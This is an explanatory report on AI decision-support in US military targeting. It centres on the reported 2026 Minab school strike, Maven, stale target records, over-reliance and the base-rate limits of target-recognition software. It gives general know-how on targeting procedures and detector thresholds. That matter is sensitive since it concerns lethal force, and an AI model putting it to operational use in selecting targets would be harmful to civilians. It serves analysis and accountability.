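# Military over-reliance on AI in targeting and the risk of striking the wrong target

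## What does AI do in military targeting, and what counts as relying on it too much?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, matching a weapon to it and judging the result. Armed forces call the whole sequence, from finding a target to assessing the strike, the kill chain. People used to do nearly all of it by hand. Analysts studied photographs, kept files on enemy sites and built target lists from them. Software now does part of this work by picking out vehicles in drone video, merging reports from many sensors onto one map, ranking possible targets and suggesting which aircraft or missile to send. The United States has drawn most of the attention, but *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also names China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

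Public debate over AI in targeting intensified after 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, US forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the same day, a US missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab, and critics suspected that officers had relied too much on AI. Judging such a suspicion requires knowing which system was used, at which step, and what evidence there was that it could do the job.

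### Three technologies that share a name

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers and policymakers should avoid the word "AI" where they can and name the system they mean, because a criticism of one system often does not apply to another. In targeting, "AI" can refer to at least three kinds of system.

Automatic target recognition software detects objects in sensor data, such as a picture or radar return, and labels them, for example as "truck" or "launcher". A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s, first using hand-written decision trees and more recently models that learn patterns from data. An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Wood and colleagues distinguish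 weapons that take over only in the final stage of an engagement, for instance after losing the link to the operator, from weapons that run the entire engagement and from swarms that act together. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates people chose fits none of these categories, even if its navigation is sophisticated.

The same recognition model can draw a box around a truck on an analyst's screen or steer a drone into it. The two uses differ in whether a person has to act between recognition and strike. A system with a person "in the loop" cannot attack until that person approves the particular strike, while a system with a person "on the loop" attacks by itself unless the person watching stops it. Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to Military Times keep a person in the loop. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the firm Aero Center, said that the operator always commands the final hit.

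Neither phrase specifies how much the person knows or how long they have to decide. An officer who studies one target for two days and an officer who clicks through one a minute are both "in the loop". For a decision-support system, "in the loop" is almost uninformative because a person is in the loop by definition.

### What Maven combines and shows

The Maven Smart System, or Maven, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used to sort drone footage with image-recognition software. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took its place soon afterwards.

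Maven mainly brings data together in one place. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited by CSIS. Before Maven, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents came in incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts of separate terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time just collecting data.

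On Maven's map, recognition models mark possible targets in live video with yellow boxes, and users can check the labels. Without leaving the program, a user can select a boxed object, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems.

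In the terms above, Maven is a decision-support system with automatic target recognition among its inputs. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, objects to calling it an "AI targeting system" and faults commentators for looking at raw software capability and ignoring the organisation around it. The criticism of commentators is fair, since much of what Maven does is move data between offices, but the objection to the label goes too far for a product that can itself suggest targets. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the performance figures in its guide all concern speed or staffing, and none measures mistakes.

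Accounts of the language model's role inside Maven vary more. The model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon has since told its contractors to remove it, after a dispute over limits on its use. Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scanned and summarised documents. Vision of Humanity similarly says in *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* that it put intelligence reports into plain language.

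Other accounts give Claude a much larger role. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list, for example, radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* cites a press account in which three people familiar with Maven said the platform and Claude together found and prioritised 1,000 targets.

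Some of this disagreement arises because some accounts describe what the software can do and others describe what officers did with it. None of them identifies which entries on the Iran target lists involved Claude, and Forecast International considers it a mistake to treat the model as the main driver. Even a limited role matters, because an officer who reads a summary instead of the reports misses whatever the summary left out.

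### One fixed site through the kill chain

A walled compound that analysts believe to be a naval supply depot is a deliberate target, because planners pick and prepare such a site in advance. A launcher that turns up on a road during the fighting is a target of opportunity, and staff must apply the same standards to it in far less time. The table uses the depot as its example and takes the traditional roles from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US military's targeting doctrine, and its companion instructions. Details may have changed since.

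| Step | Who traditionally does it | Where AI now enters |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Intelligence analysts | Image software labels objects; a language model summarises documents |
| Target vetting | Analysts at four intelligence agencies, who vote | No role in the published rules |
| No-strike check | The regional command's no-strike coordinator | Maven can show data on civilian populations on the same map |
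| Legal review | Military lawyers, who advise a senior officer | Claude drafted justifications, according to Military Times |
| Commander's approval | The joint force commander or a delegate | Maven ranks targets and proposes weapons |
| Strike | Unit planners and crews | Users can send the order through Maven |
| Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Maven can turn damage reports into new target lists, according to Klare |

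Militaries today use AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, as Albergotti points out. They use it less for a depot that has been on a target list for years than a reader might infer from the right-hand column.

The depot is first entered as a record. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) require the record to include an identification number, a code for the site's function, coordinates and a description. It goes into a central database that is copied across hundreds of nodes and supplies the contents of each target's electronic folder, so corrections and mistakes both reach everyone. In peacetime planning, staff must recheck target images every five years and should review target lists at least every three. In a crisis, they must recheck the relevant images as quickly as possible before operations begin. Each command also sets a maximum age for the intelligence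 behind its targets, and a target whose intelligence is older than that comes off the list.

Target vetting checks whether the depot really is a depot. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency each agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency with no intelligence of its own on the site abstains, so a vote can have no objections even when the agencies know little about the target. A routine round handles about 20 targets in ten working days, while an urgent one takes up to 48 hours. At 20 targets a round, 1,000 targets need 50 rounds, which is manageable over years of planning but hard to imagine during a campaign.

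Commanders may skip the vetting vote, although the 2016 standards advise against skipping it. The 2018 Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine calls vetting optional and recommends reserving it for sites at high risk of mischaracterisation or with a possible civilian use. This is a sensible way to ration analysts' time, but nobody would have a reason to request a vote on a site whose out-of-date record looks ordinary.

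The no-strike list, which records places that forces may not attack, such as schools and hospitals, is stored in the same database as the target lists. A school that no one has entered in the database will therefore not be on the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires a protected site inside a military base to have its own record, and requires staff to assume that the site still serves its protected purpose unless they confirm otherwise.

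Analysts then estimate the harm to the depot's surroundings. They should use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a commander's waiver. This requirement is at best a partial remedy for stale records, because the same instruction specifies that the age limit does not set a schedule for refreshing the database. The instruction also does not make identification the estimator's main responsibility, so analysts look at a recent image of the depot mainly to see what stands next to it.

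The law of war permits attacks only on military objectives and requires feasible precautions to verify that a target is one. The lawyer who advises on this and the officer who validates the target work largely from the target folder, and so from the original record. Former officials told Albergotti that after the commander has approved the list, reviewers usually look at the targets once more in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. This comparison may be the most useful thing AI can do for a fixed site, but in this account it runs only after a person has become suspicious.

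The unit then carries out the strike, but must cancel it if it becomes apparent that the site is not a military objective. Analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to hit the site again.

### Three kinds of misidentification

Misidentification means mistaking a civilian person or object for a military target. It differs from collateral damage, in which the attacker identifies the target correctly but harms civilians nearby.

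A recognition error occurs when a sensor or algorithm misidentifies an object, such as when software labels a farm lorry in drone video as a rocket launcher. A record error comes from a false or outdated database entry. The Minab strike appears to have resulted from one. According to Military Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from old intelligence that did not show the school. An inference error occurs when a pattern of indirect signs makes a person or place look military. For example, an analyst might mark a taxi driver as a fighter because the driver's phone spent several nights near the phones of known fighters.

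Each kind of error needs its own remedy. Better image software would catch the error about the lorry but not the one about the taxi driver, whose phone was where the data placed it. New satellite images expose an outdated record only if someone compares the two. One kind of error can also become another. Once an analyst saves a wrong label to the database, a recognition error becomes a record error, and the next reader sees only the entry.

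### Defining over-reliance so that evidence can settle it

Over-reliance means trusting a system to do things that no one has shown it can do, including checks its makers never built into it. To test for it, an investigator has to compare what the system has been shown to do, and under what conditions, with what its users assumed it did. The checks that users dropped or shortened are evidence of those assumptions.

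Sometimes the gap is a number. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while its confidence score stood at 90 per cent, Major General Daniel Simpson said at the time, in remarks that Military Times recounts. A user who took the score at face value would have overrated the program by 65 percentage points. (The program is too old to say much about current software.)

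With Maven, any gap between what the system does and what users assume it does is harder to see. The public evidence supports the view that it gathers data and saves time. Its map can show a detection from live video beside a record that nobody has opened in years, and a hurried user might assume that somebody has recently verified everything on it. The main capabilities that CSIS lists include target management and image detection, but no separate function for testing whether an old record is still true, though the list is not exhaustive.

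Concern about relying too much on automation in targeting predates language models. In their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned staff against letting automation substitute for targeting expertise. In their example, a program pulls in weather data automatically, the planner cannot tell whether a forecaster has reviewed it, and a decision about risk ends up based on expired information, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

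Over-reliance also covers more than automation bias, which is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, or to stop looking for such evidence. Klare uses "automation bias" for the growing reliance itself, which obscures this distinction. An organisation can rely too much on AI even when its reviewers are alert, if they have no time, or no colleagues left to ask, because the command assumed that software had made them unnecessary.

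So far the best-known statements about over-reliance are warnings rather than measurements. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti of a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Researchers could measure how often reviewers reject a suggested target, how long they spend on each, and whether they notice false ones that a tester has planted. To attribute a single mistaken strike to over-reliance, an investigator would have to show not only that someone used Maven, but also that people skipped or rushed a check because of the software and that the check would have caught the mistake.

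## How did the United States come to strike a school in Minab?

On the morning of Saturday, 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US Central Command had wrongly listed the building as a military target. Nothing made public suggests that either missile malfunctioned or strayed.

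The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Anyone can check the satellite photographs that show how the site changed over the years, but almost all public information about what happened inside the US military comes from people who spoke anonymously. Most of that information comes from two reports. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. A CNN report of 7 July cites three unnamed sources who said commanders bypassed warnings. Outlets in several languages have retold CNN's report, which makes it look better corroborated than it is.

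### From naval compound to primary school

In satellite images from 2013, the school building is part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times dates the finished walls and entrances to 2017, which is consistent if the fence went up first. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch, rows for school assembly and play markings on the ground.

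The school operated openly. Albergotti mentions that Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings. An analyst could have learned what the building was from public information online.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Guards' navy still used buildings on the school's block and that those buildings were a top target. Four days after the strike, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) compared commercial images and found damage across the complex. The pattern suggested a precision strike on the whole complex, including the school, which may have been hit because the targeting information was outdated. Later reporting has supported this interpretation.

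The school building was itself on the US target list, reportedly labelled a factory, according to The Washington Post (2026). This rules out the most common explanation for civilian deaths near a base, that a weapon aimed at soldiers did more damage than expected. Inquiry officials told Bloomberg that the building was classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A target record can list both an owner and a function, so the two descriptions may come from the same entry. Whichever label the planners saw was about a decade out of date, so the strike resulted from an error in the records.

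### A note outside the targeting database

In 2019, at least one American analyst noticed the changes to the site and logged remarks about them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the database from which the military develops its targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes an earlier Bloomberg investigation. People building a strike list would therefore not see the remarks.

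CNN's sources described much the same failure. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that one source said a separate surveillance tool had detected changes to the compound, but the finding never reached the main database or the decision-makers. Two newsrooms with anonymous sources agree on this point, which makes it one of the firmer claims about the internal process.

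The database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, has been building a more automated successor called MARS, but the changeover is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office were already pointing to long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Straight Arrow News reports that the outdated intelligence on Iran came from both systems. If so, the newer database did not solve the problem, because moving an old entry into new software does not update it.

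The United States also had stale target records in Syria in the mid-2010s, when its data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, blamed neglect of the people who do targeting as well as the machines. He called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counter-terrorism, and said that as early as 2017 it was hard to find anyone to fill the jobs.

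According to the same summary, people reviewed the building several times and nobody corrected the entry. That is harder to excuse than one missed note, which could be bad luck, and it suggests that the reviewers compared the record only with other records and never checked it against the site itself. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not respond directly to Bloomberg's questions about the flaws, and instead described its analysts' work in general terms as thorough.

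The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to early 2019. By then the walls were up and children had been playing on the painted yard for at least a year. If the figure is right, the imagery already showed a school, and somebody either misread it or never checked whether the site was one. Albergotti's sources favoured the first explanation and said officials had missed subtle changes in the imagery, although a painted football pitch should be fairly easy to see. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. The two reports could both be right if the written description of the site was older than the photograph filed with it.

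Analysts should also have had a newer image, because the Joint Chiefs' rules call for recent images when they estimate the harm to a target's surroundings. Published accounts don't cover whether anyone made that estimate for the Minab compound with a recent image or, if someone did, what they thought the playground was.

### Warnings that commanders set aside

CNN's three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts telling users to verify certain intelligence again before relying on it, apparently because it was old. A site could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval, according to a Bulgarian summary of the CNN report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*. Senior commanders went ahead with some of the flagged targets anyway. Two of the sources said they did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike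 on the school. One source told CNN that the information was "obviously old."

Asharq Al-Awsat's *قادة أميركيون تجاهلوا تحذيرات استخباراتية قبل ضربة أصابت مدرسة في إيران*, a fuller version of the same report, attributes the pressure to President Trump and senior Pentagon officials. Trump ordered the operation before analysts had finished updating the records of thousands of Iranian targets, and the officials pressed Central Command for targets before and during the war. Analysts updated the records of the most threatening sites first, such as those with missiles and aircraft, and left the records of many fixed sites unchanged.

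This order of work made sense as a way to ration time, because a missile launcher can move overnight and can fire back, whereas a walled compound will still be there next week. But a building's use can change, and a planner who assumes that a fixed site is unchanged will miss the kind of change that happened in Minab. Commanders could easily have left an unverified fixed site off the first day's list until someone had checked it.

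If CNN's sources are right, the approval of flagged sites was the last known point where the process, if it had worked as designed, would have forced a person to look again. In every account, what went wrong there can be explained without AI. But the evidence is thin. Nobody has published the alert on the Minab record or named the officer who approved the target, and a White House official told CNN only that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

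Another check, the target vetting vote, is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested a vote. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the vote for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Either commanders did skip it, or the vote failed to remove a ten-year-old school from the target list.

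### More than a thousand targets in a day

Inquiry officials told Bloomberg that in the final days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy ranked high on Central Command's list because it can disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. The officials said the order left less time to finalise each target.

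Staff then entered the school into Maven with other potential targets while it was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such a list and work out how each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times.

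A staff that assembles a target list faster could use the saved hours to check the targets. Published accounts give no sign that Central Command did this, and the order for a huge first day of strikes made it unlikely. Slower preparation also used to give many people a reason to open the same file, and any of them might have noticed that the latest photograph did not match the description. However, reviewers with plenty of time had failed to notice this for years before the war.

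### The missing civilian-harm review

Central Command had a civilian harm mitigation team whose job was to consider the civilians around a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts across the Pentagon had shrunk the team from ten people to one. Inquiry officials said nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

They cited both the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations. The second reason deserves more attention than it has had, because even a full team of ten could not have reviewed a target that planners never showed it. According to Straight Arrow News, ProPublica has reported that officials later refilled a handful of the lost posts, but that would not help if planners continued to leave the team out.

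This kind of review was never required, though it had become routine in recent years. Staff map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether civilians are likely to be present and look for ways to strike with less risk to them. Officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school.

A review might well have caught the mistake. Someone mapping civilian life around a base has to look beyond the target record, and even an ordinary web search turned up this school. But the reviewer would have been working from a file that called the building military, and with more than 1,000 targets for the first day, a team of ten would have had over 100 each. The missing review was a lost chance to catch the mistake, but the evidence does not show that it would have done so.

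### The strike and the number of dead

Saturday is a working day in Iran, and the children were in class. The staff heard about attacks on Tehran that morning and had begun calling parents to collect their children when the missiles hit at about 11:20. Many parents had not yet arrived, and several who had were killed.

The evidence that the missiles were American was strong from the first weeks, and Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, assembled it in March. The investigative group Bellingcat had located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring naval base on the day of the school strike, and munitions experts who examined photographs of fragments found them consistent with Tomahawk parts. No other country in the war is known to operate the missile. Just Security's analysis mentions a third strike, while the Los Angeles Times reported that two missiles hit the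 school and its grounds.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The first two stages of the standard damage assessment, completed within a week, also indicated US responsibility, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), citing an unnamed US official in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, report that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault by 11 March. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two people briefed on the findings, who said Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

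The death toll is still disputed, but independent groups have checked parts of the Iranian figures. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of names and immediately matched some of them to details on body bags and caskets. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, last updated its own count on 8 October and also recorded at least 95 wounded.

| Deaths | Who gave the figure | Where it appears |
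|---|---|---|
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media | Cohen |
| At least 175 | Iranian authorities, to The New York Times | Human Rights Watch |
| At least 165 civilians | No origin given | Bowman and colleagues |
| At least 157 | Airwars, from its own assessment | Airwars |
| 156, including 120 children | Amnesty International | Straight Arrow News |
| 156, including 120 children | The local prosecutor's office | *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца* |
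| More than 150, including at least 123 children | Bloomberg | Los Angeles Times |

The lower figures are probably more accurate. The count of 156 is broken down into pupils, teachers, parents and others, which makes it easier to check than a single total. The difference between 120 and 123 children may come from three pupils whom Iranian officials presume dead but whose remains searchers never found. The state media total of 182 dates from the early weeks, when victims were still being identified, but news organisations still repeat it. By any of these counts, the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

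### Was AI to blame?

In the weeks after the strike, people with knowledge of the campaign mostly doubted that AI was to blame. Albergotti spoke to former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing, who blamed the thousands of humans who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists over many years. By their account, the compound had probably been on such a list for a long time, and AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans make the final decisions. That may well be true, but a person who makes the final decision can still rely too much on what the software shows.

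The inquiry officials who spoke to Bloomberg months later gave a different emphasis, saying that some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. These staff expected the system to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that staff who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

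These accounts concern different stages of the error, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources attributed the false record to human neglect that began years before the war. The inquiry officials described why nobody caught the record in February 2026, and Palantir addressed whose job it was to catch it. All three accounts can be right. People let a record go stale, the software carried it forward as designed, and some users assumed the software had been checking it.

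The comparison undermines two of the stronger claims. Albergotti concluded in March that the early speculation about AI was wrong. That was a reasonable view of who made the original error, but it came before the inquiry officials described how Central Command used Maven. Palantir's statement covers less than it appears to, because software can meet its contract in full and still leave users with a false idea of what it checks. According to one anonymous person, the company has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, so the check was possible, and its absence in February was a choice about what the product should do.

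All of these speakers have a stake in how the strike is explained. Palantir sells the system, and several former senior officers now work for the company, some of them inside Central Command's headquarters. Pentagon officials might rather discuss misplaced trust in software than their superiors' decisions. But they also blamed the rushed order and the cuts to civilian protection, both of which came from the top. That makes them more credible than if they had blamed Maven alone.

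Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are the hardest to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources said staff wrongly expected software to warn them about old intelligence, while CNN's said software did issue such warnings and commanders overrode them. The alerts may have belonged to the target-development platform and not carried over into Maven. A senior officer could then have cleared a flagged site at an early stage, and everyone later in the process would have seen a target with no warning attached. Both accounts would then be accurate, and the staff's trust in Maven would be easier to understand. If everyone could see the alerts throughout, however, over-reliance on AI explains very little, because people ignored correct warnings. No source has said which of these happened.

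The case for blaming over-reliance is therefore incomplete. Staff used Maven, and a proper check would very probably have caught the error, since almost any recent photograph of the site shows a school. However, the evidence that anyone skipped or rushed a check because of the software is weak. Inquiry officials said that staff trusted Maven to find stale data, but nobody has identified a specific check that anyone dropped for that reason, and the order for a massive first day would have left less time for checks with or without Maven. On the present evidence, over-reliance was a plausible contributing cause, but the uncorrected record and the decision to strike without verifying it again explain more of what happened.

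No public evidence supports the stronger accusation that an AI system picked the school by itself. Journalists have reported that Anthropic's Claude helped to suggest about 1,000 targets for the first day, and US forces struck about that many. The matching totals do not show that Claude proposed this site, which had a military classification long before Claude existed. Amnesty International USA complained in June that there was still no information on whether AI had a part in the targeting decision. It noted that Anthropic's chief executive had admitted not knowing whether or how the company's software helped to select targets in Iran.

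The school entered Maven as one of many candidate targets and came out as a recommended first-day target. Maven can rank targets, but it is still unclear whether its software raised the school's priority or officers did so using Maven as a workspace. The system's logs should show which, but they remain secret. Even if the software ranked the school highly, it would not have chosen the school unprompted, because people had already labeled the building a Guard facility in the system.

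### The unreleased report

The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry in March. NPR (2026) described it as a "15-6" investigation, a type of US Army administrative inquiry, and said that American responsibility was no longer in doubt and that the inquiry was meant to establish how the mistake happened. A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, led the inquiry and submitted findings in April. Central Command has held them since.

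CNN's sources also said Central Command "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviewing those involved, so that only a handful of officers could see it. Commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used that information to avoid another such mistake. The sources also said nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. They called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official disputed their interpretation, saying the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and the delay came from failures that went back years and involved many layers.

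The official's explanation is possible, since the failures in this case go back to at least 2019. But the sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat of what had happened a year earlier, when a third-stage assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted the president's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The findings leaked, and the agency's director later lost the job.

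According to Airwars, as of June the United States had not officially acknowledged causing civilian harm and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted that there could be a conclusive report and speculated, without offering evidence, that images of the missile fragments might be "AI generated".

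Congress has tried several times to make the Pentagon release its report. In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reported an attempt to withhold the defense secretary's travel money until it did. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account in a letter to Hegseth and Cooper. In another letter on 24 July, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the school had remained on a list of verified targets after an analyst raised concerns in 2019. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

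In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that the report would stay private until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The sources said no final date had been set, and a Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), citing The Atlantic, wrote that the causes of the strike had still not been given. No news of a release had appeared by early December.

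Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been all but complete for months. The House version of the annual defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after the final report is finished to send it to the House Armed Services Committee, so the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as open.

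## How reliably can AI recognise a military target?

The false label in Minab apparently came from a database rather than from image-recognition software. But when a target has no file, the first label may come from such software. How often the software is right depends heavily on where people use it and how many real targets there are to find.

### How a detector works

Automatic target recognition software is built around a program called a detector. Developers train it on pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it with a class, such as "tank" or "lorry". The program predicts the boxes and classes, and an algorithm compares its predictions with the human labels and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the program identifies each class only by whatever shapes, textures and backgrounds went with that label in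 the training pictures.

Labelling images accurately is expensive. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project. Manson told The Wire China that the Pentagon first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images when they got fed up. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

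A satellite picture is often too large to process at once, so software cuts it into overlapping tiles. *GeoScope* (2026), a study of very large aerial images, used tiles of 400 pixels that overlapped by a quarter. In each tile, the detector proposes boxes that may contain an object and gives each box a score for every class of object. One box might score 0.72 for "launcher" and 0.21 for "lorry". The software then merges duplicate boxes around the same object, discards any box that scores below a confidence threshold, and shows the analyst only the boxes that remain.

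A low detection threshold picks up faint and half-hidden targets along with many false alarms, and raising it removes some of both. People choose the threshold, and the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Someone hunting for a missile launcher before it fires may accept twenty false detections for each real one, provided that a person checks them all, but the same setting would be reckless in a drone that attacks whatever it detects.

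Recall is the share of real targets that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets. Officials and journalists usually give a single figure for "accuracy", which could mean any of these or the share of all objects labelled correctly.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that software examines 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military, and correctly classifies 95 per cent of the military buildings and 95 per cent of the non-military ones.

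| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military buildings | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilian buildings | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The software flags 590 buildings, of which only 95 are military, so its precision is about 16 per cent and roughly five in six flagged buildings are civilian. If 5,000 of the 10,000 buildings were military, the same software would flag 4,750 correctly and 250 wrongly, for a precision of 95 per cent. The two cases differ only in the base rate, which is the share of all buildings that are military.

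For recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is small, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are targets. To reach 95 per cent precision in the first case with the same recall, the software could flag only five of the 9,900 civilian buildings, so its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

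Proving such a low rate takes many civilian images. *SAMChat* (2025), which trained a small AI model to recognise air-defence missile sites in satellite images, added 100 civilian images to check for false alarms. This was a sensible check for crude failure, but a model that got all 100 right could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At 3 per cent, it would flag some 300 of the 9,900 civilian buildings.

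*GeoScope* ran three detectors on aerial images and found that they overcounted in views with few objects, as we would expect from this arithmetic. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed in Ukraine, long after US forces began using it there. At that rate, it would produce 1,000 false detections in an area ten kilometres on each side. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which was using Maven to help Ukraine, passed on 267 possible targets on its busiest day. Someone or something must have filtered out most of the false detections before then, and the system's safety depended on how well that filtering worked.

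An armed force can improve these odds without a better detector. It can limit its search to areas where other intelligence suggests there are military targets, which raises the base rate. It can also check each flagged building again with a separate method. If that method were also 95 per cent accurate, about 90 military and 25 civilian buildings would remain of the 590 flagged, and precision would rise to 78 per cent. This works only if the two methods make different mistakes, and two programs trained on the same pictures would probably make the same ones.

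### The figures for Maven and the Air Force

The best-known figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report and are now dated. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report. Military Times reports that Maven's rate dropped below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

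The 60 per cent figure seems to be recall, the share of objects in the images that Maven found and labelled correctly. If so, it doesn't measure how many of Maven's boxes were wrong. Neither account includes how long the people took. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers had long struggled to compare the software with people, partly because they had no baseline for human performance and partly because algorithms could scan far more territory than any person. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no new accuracy figure.

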